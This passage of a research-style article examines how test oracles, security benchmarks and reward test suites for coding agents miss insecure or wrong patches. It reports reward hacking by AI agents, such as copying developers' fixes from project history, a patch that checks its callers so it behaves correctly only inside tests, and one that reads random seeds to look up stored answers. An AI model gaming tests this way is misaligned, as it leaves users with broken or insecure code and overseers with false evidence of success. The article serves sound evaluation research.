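    for length in range(1, 5):
        for parts in product(PARTS, repeat=length):
            name = "/".join(parts)
            try:
                text = read_user_file("/data/alice", name)
            except (OSError, ValueError):
                continue              # refusing is always allowed
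            assert "FORBIDDEN" not in text, name
```

Before the test runs, the tester puts the word FORBIDDEN in `/data/other/key`. The test then builds 2,800 names by joining up to four parts with slashes, and fails if the function returns text containing that word for any of them. The tester doesn't have to work out the right response to any of the names.

On the insecure function, seven of the 2,800 names return the forbidden text, so the test fails. The half-right check, which refuses double dots, blocks six of them but misses `/data/other/key`, which the test builds from an empty part followed by `data`, `other` and `key`. The half-right check would have passed if the tester had used at most three parts per name or left the empty part off the list, so a test with a general rule still needs good inputs.

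This oracle is also weaker than the original requirement, because it only detects forbidden text in the reply. A function that opened the key file and returned nothing would violate the property but still pass. A function that refused every request would also pass, as it would for any safety property.

Metamorphic testing checks how the results of several runs relate to each other. Barr and colleagues use the example of a program that computes e^*x*. The results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1 (within rounding error), and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. The method also works for programs that don't calculate numbers. For instance, a search for pages that match either of two queries should return at least as many pages as a search for one query alone.

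For `read_user_file`, one such relation is that two names for the same file should give the same outcome. The half-right function violates it by refusing `../other/key` but returning the file for `/data/other/key`. The insecure function returns the file both times, so it passes. It does violate a second relation, that changing the contents of the key file should never change the reply to Alice. This relation compares two runs, as noninterference does. It would also catch a function that returned the key's text backwards, which a search for the word FORBIDDEN would miss.

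Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. The idea goes back to the "pseudo-oracle" of Davis and Weyuker, a second version of a program written independently, perhaps in another language. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, although a person may have to decide which program is wrong when the outputs differ.

The results for the file-reading function show how much the choice of comparison matters:

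| Test | Insecure version | Half-right version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property: no reply contains the forbidden text | fails | fails | passes |
| Metamorphic: `../other/key` and `/data/other/key` have the same outcome | passes | fails | passes |
| Metamorphic: changing the key file changes no reply | fails | fails | passes |
| Differential: same outcomes as the repaired version | fails | fails | passes |
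| Differential: same outcomes as another insecure version | passes | fails | fails |

All but the two-name comparison use the 2,800 generated names, and the differential tests treat all refusals and errors as the same outcome. In the last row, the test rejects the only secure function because its reference program has the flaw. Two coding agents could both leave out the containment check, and a differential test would then report no problem because their programs agree.

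### Does a model's oracle record what the code should do?

Developers increasingly ask language models to write the oracle. The model can base it on what the program is supposed to do or on what it does now, and these differ whenever the code is wrong. Most tools make the second option easy. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey, found that of 20 methods for generating oracles with language models, 75% give the model the program under test, but only 30% give it a specification and 20% documentation.

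In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models a Java program and a test assertion and asked whether the assertion was correct. Some models were given correct assertions beside correct code, and similar assertions beside code with a planted fault. A model that judged by the intended behaviour would accept both sets equally often. When GPT-4o-mini could see the whole class, it accepted 60% of the correct assertions beside correct code but 47% beside faulty code. For DeepSeek V3, the share fell from 55% to 39%.

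The models also relied on names to guess what a program was for. Replacing descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0` reduced accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. These models are now old, but later research has found the same problem in a realistic workflow.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 code changes from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the faulty code and wrote tests for the changed lines, with up to six turns to get each test to pass. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and correct versions.

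Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that expected that error.

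The procedure encourages this, because it has the model revise a test until it passes. The figures therefore reflect both this way of using the model and how well it understands the code. But the procedure is common. Ordinary tools of this kind discard tests that fail on the current code, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each project, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end. If the fault is a security flaw, a developer who repairs it will see the test fail and may think the repair broke something. If the test is part of a training reward, the secure code loses reward.

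A possible remedy is to hide the code and give the model only the requirements. Ma and Nasir U. (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with five models on ten real Java bugs. The models' oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. This was a small pilot study, and the researchers wrote the requirements from the differences between the buggy and fixed code, so each requirement described the behaviour relevant to the bug.

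Stronger models can write more useful tests from an ordinary bug report or feature request. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 such tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches, which the benchmarks' official tests labelled right or wrong. It excluded tasks on which many agents easily wrote a test that failed before the human fix and passed after it. Claude Opus 5 still produced such tests on 68% of the remaining tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 59%, so these agents clearly did more than copy the existing behaviour.

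But their tests were often too strict. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones. For Caddy, a web server, one of the model's tests required an error when a certain setting was empty, though neither the request nor the official tests required one. The same test didn't check the order of network addresses, which the official tests checked.

An average rejection rate can also hide individual failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch on only 48% of tasks. They rejected all the wrong patches, accepted all the correct ones and distinguished the original code from the human fix on 9% of tasks. The official tests determined which patches counted as correct, so a patch with a security flaw that those tests missed would be labeled correct.

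The tests that agents write have gaps like those Shi and colleagues found in model-written tests. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks and replaced the code under test with a stub that does nothing, to see whether the tests would fail. They also used a checklist of cases that experts thought the tests should cover. Models passed the stub check more often than the checklist, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points. The four original tests of `read_user_file` would fail on a stub, since it would not return Alice's notes, but none of them covers other users' files.

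A model that works only from the request might also leave out those files. The request here was for "a function that returns a file by name", and an oracle could follow it exactly without checking whose file the function returned.

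## How often is agent-written code that passes its tests insecure?

An agent working from such a request can omit the same check. To measure how often this happens, researchers give agents ordinary feature requests and then run security tests that the agents have not seen. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from 100 open-source Python projects. In "vibe coding", people describe the software they want and accept an agent's code with little review.

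### How SusVibes works

Each task comes from a security flaw that developers later fixed. Zhao and colleagues took the project's code from just before the fix and had an agent delete the flawed feature. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security, and a third checked that the request covered everything in the fixed version. The agent under test receives the request, the rest of the project and a general reminder to follow good security practice, and must write the feature again.

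The tasks average 66.9 functional tests, which check that the feature works, and 3.5 security tests, which check for the old flaw. The security tests come from the developers' fix. Because such tests can be too strict, five software engineers reviewed them for 200 candidate tasks. They judged that 6.5% of the tests depended on details of the original fix, and that another 44.0% might reject some unusual but secure code. The engineers rewrote these tests where they could, and 186 tasks remained.

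In one task, an agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. When an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a dummy calculation so that its reply takes about as long as any other. The agent's version replied immediately, so an attacker who timed the replies could learn which user names exist. In another task, an agent restored the code for login sessions in a web library. Its code stored the maximum age of a session but never compared it with the session's actual age, so a stolen login cookie would keep working after it should have expired.

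### The share of passing patches that are insecure

Zhao and colleagues report FuncPass, the percentage of tasks whose patch passes the functional tests, and SecPass, the percentage whose patch passes both the functional and security tests. Dividing SecPass by FuncPass therefore gives the share of working patches that also pass the security tests.

The best functional score came from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in the agent program SWE-agent. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks, but only 11.8% of its patches were both correct and secure, so 79.3% of the patches that worked were insecure. This share ranged from 59% to 86% across all 12 combinations of model and agent program.

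Gemini 2.5 Pro, run in the agent program OpenHands, had the lowest share, but it solved only a fifth of the tasks. A weak model may look safer because it solves only the easier tasks. To reduce this problem, Zhao and colleagues also compared the four models on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the most secure, but only 30.4% of its solutions passed the security tests. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 18.3%.

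Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid helped only a little. With this hint, Claude Sonnet 4's SecPass rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while its FuncPass fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. About 73% of its working patches were still insecure.

Newer models write working code much more often. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) used the agent program OpenCode to run GPT-5.4 on the 186 tasks. The model reached 93.0% FuncPass but only 28.5% SecPass, so about 69% of its working patches failed the security tests. The agent program greatly affected FuncPass, which was only 54.3% for the same model in SWE-agent. These scores use the benchmark's pass criteria, which allow a set number of test failures on some tasks.

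Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, keeps a public leaderboard based on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. In June 2026, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 21 combinations, and the highest SecPass was 24.0%. By September, two newer combinations had scored higher. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives 36.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Four days earlier, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) had given 37.4% for Fable 5.1, a difference of one task.

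The table gives patch counts calculated from the published percentages. The first two rows use the 186 tasks in the current version of SusVibes, and the others use 179 tasks from the earlier version.

| Model and agent program | Passed functional tests | Also passed security tests | Share of passing patches that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 106 of 186 | 22 | 79% |
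| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 173 of 186 | 53 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 99 of 179 | 14 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 152 of 179 | 20 | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 121 of 179 | 36 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 132 of 179 | 58 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 147 of 179 | 61 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 156 of 179 | 66 | 58% |

On the leaderboard's tasks, the share of passing patches that were insecure has fallen from 86% for Claude Sonnet 4 to less than 60% for the best recent models. However, better functional scores did not always bring better security. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the functional tests on 53 more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4, but only six more of its patches were secure.

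The order of the top three means little, because *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) repeated one evaluation ten times on 20 tasks and recommends allowing for an error of 2 to 3 percentage points in the published scores. The division in the last column is valid because the SecPass percentages match whole numbers of patches out of 179, not out of the passing patches. The report describes SecPass as "computed over FuncPass successes", which might suggest that the percentages already leave out patches that don't work.

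### Copied fixes and overly strict tests

An agent can pass the security tests without working out how to write secure code. The earlier version of SusVibes included each project's full history, and some agents used it to find the developers' fix. Compagna confirmed that Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent cheated this way on 163 of 200 tasks. The cheating raised its SecPass from 1.5% to 64%. Zhao and colleagues have since removed the history from their tasks.

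Removing the history doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data. The leaderboard therefore compares patches with the known fixes, examines how the agent arrived at them, and gives no credit for confirmed copying or recall. This lowered Opus 5's SecPass from 46.4% to 32.4%, and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4% in its first published result. The adjustment depends partly on a language model's judgement of suspicious cases, so the corrected scores are also estimates.

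Conversely, some of the original security tests rejected secure code. In one task from Jinja, a library for generating web pages, the program had to refuse attribute names that could be used to inject malicious code. An agent's patch refused them with the message "Invalid character in attribute name", but the test required the words "Spaces are not allowed". Compagna found 21 tasks with tests this strict and left them out of the leaderboard scores, which is why the total is 179. These tasks still help detect copying, because an agent that produces the exact wording has probably copied it.

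### Other benchmarks

Three other benchmarks also check whether code is both correct and secure, but they set different tasks and use different oracles:

| Benchmark | What the agent or model writes | Functional oracle | Security oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | A missing feature in a Python project | The project's tests | Tests from the developers' security fix |
| BaxBench | The complete server side of a web application | Functional tests | Attacks designed by experts |
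| SecureVibeBench | A change to a C or C++ project | Agreement with the human patch on the project's tests | A known exploit and a static analyser |
| DualGauge | A small program from a description alone | Expected outputs | A language model that examines what the program did |

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested in *SecureVibeBench* whether agents make the same mistakes as people in the same situation. They searched the histories of 41 projects for the exact changes that introduced memory flaws, then created 105 tasks by asking agents to make each change from the version just before it. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks and correct code for 46.7%, so about half of its correct patches had a security problem or a warning of one.

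That half includes some false alarms. Chen and colleagues labelled a correct patch "vulnerable" if the known exploit worked on it, and "suspicious" if only the static analyser reported a new problem. They examined 120 suspicious programs by hand and found that 11.4% were truly vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under some conditions and 49.6% were harmless.

Their correctness check may also exclude some secure patches. A patch counts as correct only if it gives the same test results as the human patch, which contained the flaw, so secure code will fail the check if any test requires the flawed behaviour.

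*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) paired 307 short program descriptions with functional and security tests. In each of three programming languages, the strongest of ten models wrote correct and secure code for fewer than 15% of the tasks. The strongest model's functional pass rate in Python was nearly 39%, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the study also uses "pass rate" for the share of individual tests passed rather than of whole programs. Two of the three coding agents tested did worse than a comparable model that wrote the code in one go.

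The security oracle in DualGauge examines a program's actions as well as its output. In one example, two programs receive a path that leads outside the permitted folder, and both return nothing and exit normally. One rejects the path immediately, while the other tries to open the file and fails. Only the record of the run shows the difference. But a language model makes the judgement, so some verdicts may be wrong.

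Current models do much better on short, self-contained tasks. Le and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct and secure code for about 70% of the 119 tasks in CWEval, a benchmark whose solutions are about ten lines long. On the SusVibes leaderboard, the same model reached only 20.7% in its better agent program. Different flaws and tests may account for some of this gap, but SusVibes solutions are also much longer, averaging 175 lines, and have to fit into a large existing project.

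### What goes wrong in passing patches

A patch can omit a security check, like the insecure `read_user_file`, or include an incomplete one, like the half-right version. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, counted how often each kind of failure occurs. They collected 1,030 runs from seven agent programs on 150 security tasks, and looked for "silent failures", meaning patches that pass the functional checks but contain a vulnerability. They confirmed 170:

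| Type of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: a necessary defence is missing | 82 | 48.2% |
| Introduction: the agent adds a new flaw | 52 | 30.6% |
| Inadequacy: a defence exists but is incomplete | 36 | 21.2% |

In one task, a program built a command from a user's input and ran it, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command the same way. The available tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed.

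The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the 1,030 patches, but this is not the share of passing patches that were insecure, because some patches failed the functional checks and Bai and colleagues did not examine every patch that passed. They screened the patches with Bandit, a static analyser for Python, and with a formula that adds points for signs of danger, such as user input in a program that also runs commands. They then reviewed only the flagged patches by hand. This screening flags dangerous code, so it may well miss omissions that leave no such code, like the unenforced session age in SusVibes.

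All seven agent programs used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the proportions may be quite different for current agents. Some of the programs had a second model review the code, which did not prevent any of the 170 failures. But flaws that the reviewer caught would not appear in the final patches, so these cases don't show how often such reviews succeed.

Incomplete defences are also common in DualGauge, where Patir and colleagues found that many failures occurred in programs with an insufficient security check. A reviewer who only confirms that a check exists would accept these programs.

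### What a pass adds

The share of passing patches that are secure doesn't show how much the tests contributed to it. If 30% of an agent's patches are secure before testing and 30% of the passing ones are secure, the tests have provided no information about security. Bayes' rule relates the two figures:

P(secure | pass) = P(pass | secure) × P(secure) / P(pass)

P(pass) = P(pass | secure) × P(secure) + P(pass | insecure) × P(insecure)

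The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 25% of an agent's attempts are secure, and that secure code passes the functional tests 90% of the time while insecure code passes 85% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 250 are secure and 225 of those pass, while 750 are insecure and about 638 of those pass. The chance that a passing attempt is secure is therefore 225 out of 863, or 26%, which is only one percentage point higher than the chance for any attempt.

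A pass multiplies the odds that the code is secure by the ratio of secure code's pass rate to insecure code's, which is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If insecure code passed only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9, and a pass would raise the chance that the code is secure from 25% to 75%. Raising secure code's pass rate can't have the same effect, because even at 100% the ratio would be only 1.18.

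Published results can replace some of the invented numbers. For GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, the percentages correspond to these patches:

| | Passed functional tests | Failed functional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 53 | unknown |
| Insecure | 120 | unknown |
| Total | 173 | 13 |

Of the 173 passing patches, 53 (30.6%) were secure. The scores don't show how many of the 13 failing patches were secure, so the share of all 186 patches that were secure could be anywhere from 28.5%, if none of the 13 were, to 35.5%, if all of them were. Knowing that a patch had passed therefore changed the chance that it was secure by somewhere between an increase of about two percentage points and a decrease of about five.

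A passing result could lower the chance that code is secure if security checks sometimes break ordinary features. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing code. Insecure solutions tended to become secure, but some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working.

When nearly every patch passes, a pass reveals little about any property, because the passing patches are almost the same group as all the patches. Claude Sonnet 4 presents the opposite problem, since it failed the functional tests on 80 tasks. Depending on how many of those failing patches were secure, between 12% and 55% of all its patches could be secure, compared with 21% of the passing ones. The secure share among passing patches could therefore be nine percentage points higher than the overall share or 34 points lower.

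To settle the question, researchers have to run the security tests on failing patches too. DualGauge's scoring allows for this. It measures the share of programs that are correct, called pass@1, the share that are secure whether or not they work, secure@1, and the share that are both, secure-pass@1. The chance of security is secure@1 before the functional tests, and for a program that passes them it becomes

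P(secure | pass) = secure-pass@1 / pass@1.

The difference between these two figures is exactly what the functional tests add.

### How the choice of tasks affects the results

Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. The functional tests therefore detected none of the 186 vulnerable versions that people had written. The selection rule guarantees this result, so it doesn't measure how well functional tests detect security flaws.

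The insecure `read_user_file` would qualify for the benchmark with its four original tests. If the developers had written the traversal test, the insecure version would have failed it, and Zhao and colleagues would have rejected the task. The benchmark therefore leaves out projects whose ordinary tests would have caught the flaw.

Flaws that tests catch early are also missing. When a test fails on a developer's computer, the developer usually corrects the code before anyone else sees it, so nobody reports a vulnerability. To use invented numbers again, suppose developers write 1,000 insecure changes and their tests catch 600. The other 400 reach users, who eventually report 100 of them. In a benchmark based on those 100, the tests would appear to have caught none, although they caught 60% of the insecure changes.

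In every SusVibes task, a person once made a security mistake that the functional tests missed. This doesn't determine the results for agents, because an agent can write a different insecure patch that fails those tests. But security mistakes, and tests that miss them, are probably more common in these tasks than in ordinary programming. Zhao and colleagues write that if users accept code once it passes functional tests, it will contain vulnerabilities around 80% of the time. That fairly describes Claude Sonnet 4 on these tasks, but is probably too high for everyday requests, many of which have little to do with security.

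The security tests introduce an error in the opposite direction, since they check only for the flaw that developers once fixed. About 92% of the tasks each concern a single type of weakness, and SusVibes will count a patch as secure if it avoids that weakness but contains another. The selection also favours flaws that are easy to test. Zhao and colleagues began with about 2,000 records of fixes in Python projects, and only about 450 remained after they required a recent version of Python and a change to the project's tests.

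SecureVibeBench does not allow a fair comparison between agents and people because its tasks are selected in a similar way. Every task comes from a change in which a human developer introduced a vulnerability, so the developers score zero by construction. An agent that writes secure code for 23.8% of the tasks has avoided some of their mistakes, but it may make others where the developers made none, and the benchmark has no tasks that cover those cases.

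BaxBench and DualGauge do not require that a vulnerable human-written version first pass the functional tests, so they avoid this bias. But their tasks were chosen to involve security risks, so their results don't represent ordinary requests either.

### What an unbiased estimate would need

An unbiased estimate would start with a random sample of the tasks people give to agents, whether or not the code involved has a known vulnerability. Researchers would keep every attempt, including those that fail the functional tests. They would judge each patch's security without knowing its test results, and look for any serious flaw, not just an expected one.

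Experts could not examine thousands of patches this thoroughly, but they could examine random samples of the passing and failing patches and weight the results. Suppose agents make 10,000 attempts with these (invented) results:

| | Passed functional tests | Failed functional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Patches that experts examine | 400 | 200 |
| Insecure patches they find | 40 | 50 |
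| Estimated insecure patches in total | 800 | 500 |

Each passing patch in the sample represents 20 attempts, and each failing patch represents ten. An estimated 10% of passing patches are insecure, compared with 13% of all patches, so passing raises the chance that a patch is secure from 87% to 90%. The functional tests reject 500 of 1,300 insecure patches, a detection fraction of 38%. Some of those 500 may have failed for reasons unrelated to the security flaw, so an agent could fix only the failing feature and resubmit the patch with the flaw still in it.

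The experts will also miss some flaws. The researchers could estimate how many by mixing in patches with known vulnerabilities and counting how many the experts find. If the experts find 80% of the known vulnerabilities, and those in the agents' code are equally hard to spot, the true number of insecure patches is about a quarter higher than the number the experts report.

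## How often do reward suites accept wrong patches?

Unlike the SusVibes tasks, most tasks used to train and rank coding agents are ordinary bug reports and feature requests. Several groups have audited the tests for these tasks, looking for false passes, which are patches that pass every test but are wrong, whether or not the error affects security. They usually run each patch and the task's human-written reference patch, then examine any differences in behavior.

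### Attacking a test suite on purpose

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026, extended in November 2026) measured how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that professional developers had screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. For each task, a language model acting as an attacker received the issue (the bug report or feature request), the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

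A passing patch may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference patch. A program first looked for copies of the reference, ignoring spacing and comments. For the rest, a second model wrote a probe, a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked which inputs the issue described. Rajan ran the probe on both patches and called a task "hackable" if any passing patch gave a different result from the reference. To exclude random differences, Rajan ran the reference twice and ignored inputs on which its results varied between runs.

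Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, wrote patches that passed on 14 tasks. On three of these, it only reproduced the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. One patch looked up which functions had called it and behaved correctly only inside two particular tests. Another was supposed to pass a user's encryption settings to a database program, but did so only for the certificate name used in the test.

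A stronger attacker found far more, although the tests were the same:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Together, the three runs in the second row found hacks for 35 of the 49 tasks, or 71%. A hackability rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, and a longer or better search can raise it but not lower it. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the reference. It may have memorised those fixes, or the correct fix may have been the shortest way to pass the tests.

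These rates overstate the problem for two reasons. An agent in training usually sees neither the reference patch nor the new tests, and it is trying to solve the task. A patch can also differ from the reference without being wrong. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on only eight of the 49 tasks (16.3%). All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be higher or lower.

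Rajan also used the results of 134 earlier submissions to SWE-bench to check whether ordinary agents do better on hackable tasks. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because a task that one model can pass at all is probably easier for other models too. After Rajan allowed for that and combined the three runs, a modest gap remained. A random choice of comparable tasks would produce a gap that large only 1.4% of the time.

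### False passes in real training data

Rajan then examined patches that had already been used to train an agent. They came from SWE-smith, a project that creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code. Its developers released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) and used them to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each trajectory because its final patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward that selected the training examples.

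Rajan left out patches identical to the reference and probed one patch per task in 12 projects, with clear results for 873:

| Result | Patches | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 6.9% |
| Judged a wrong fix by Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well | 56 | 6.4% |

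Of the 169 patches that differed on a described case, Opus 5.5 judged 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless ones differed only in ordering, formatting or random draws. In 15 cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. One wrong fix detected the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a stored table.

No human labelled any of these cases. The two reviewers disagreed fairly often, and Sonnet 5.5 judged 32 more patches wrong, which brings the share that at least one reviewer judged wrong to 10.5%. The reviewers and the model that wrote the probes belong to the same model family, so they could share blind spots.

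The same procedure gave somewhat lower rates for two other collections. In R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real project changes, Opus 5.5 judged 26 of 485 patches wrong (5.4%). In Open-SWE-Traces, a collection from Nvidia, Rajan used a stricter review and confirmed that nine of 384 patches were wrong (2.3%). For two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated work that the human developers had included in the same change, so a patch could leave the issue unfixed and still earn the full reward.

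### Audits of benchmark results

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited 877 passing patches behind three agents' published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with the reference patch, a weakness that is easy to fix. When the researchers ran all of a project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

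They then built a tool, PatchDiff, in which a language model writes tests that pass on one patch and fail on the other. It found different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue was too vague about the intended behaviour. They estimated by extrapolation that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

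In one example, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The reference patch corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false reports but also allowed coordinates that were actually imaginary. An agent could bypass a permission check in the same way, though this example doesn't concern security.

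In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests, then reviewed by hand every case in which a passing patch and the reference gave different results. They found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task from the plotting library Seaborn, a function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test covered only data missing from both. They also found errors in the program that reads the test results, which sometimes read a line of commentary as a test name. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

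*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its more thorough tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected 105. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

Their method uses both coverage and mutants. A model first writes tests for the issue, then adds tests for relevant lines that the first tests don't run. Another step creates mutants, which are wrong patches that pass the original tests, and the model writes tests to reject those that still pass. The initial tests exposed at least one false pass on 190 tasks. Coverage guidance raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Running more of the code helped much less than seeing plausible mistakes, probably because most of the wrongly accepted patches ran the right code but computed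 the wrong result.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined each passing patch individually. An audit agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. Each test must pass on the reference patch and fail on the agent's patch. A second agent then checks that the task really requires the behaviour. This process refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks, or 34.4%.

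Estimates for SWE-bench Verified alone vary widely:

| Audit | Passing patches | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues, as rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 | 7.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | about 11% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The patches in these audits came from different agents, so better agents may explain some of the variation. The audits also differed in how hard they searched for errors and what they counted as wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against relying on a single rate for such reasons, including that the set of patches an audit counts can change and that the labels depend on the reference patch.

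TestJack's overall refutation rate of 34.4% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSWE, which uses new tasks and tests written to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks, supplied 2,848 of the 4,487 patches and had a refutation rate of 43.5%. Rajan audited a later version of DeepSWE and found that 542 of 1,344 patches, about 40%, gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of those 542 were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all the patches audited. The two audits used different patches and models, but much of the gap between their results may come from different standards for which differences count as errors.

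### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%). That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only difficult tasks, but those 82 alone are about 16% of the benchmark.

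The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A correct patch that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests required features missing from the description. For example, one SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

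OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended. In July 2026, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had overly strict tests, while others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers judged such low-coverage tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the automated review put the figure at 4.1%. These figures count tasks, so they aren't comparable with the 29.2% of passing patches that Yao and colleagues refuted on the same benchmark.

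Repairs reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks, and 642 tasks remained after the repairs. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 tasks and confirmed a hack on 23. Another 35 had a passing patch that the probes could neither confirm as a hack nor clear.

Tests added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating their final results.

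### When a model repairs the tests

Rajan also asked a model to write tests that would block the patches its attacker had found. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a correct solution. Some had ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong import. One test checked that `escape()` decodes text, although the function is supposed to encode it.

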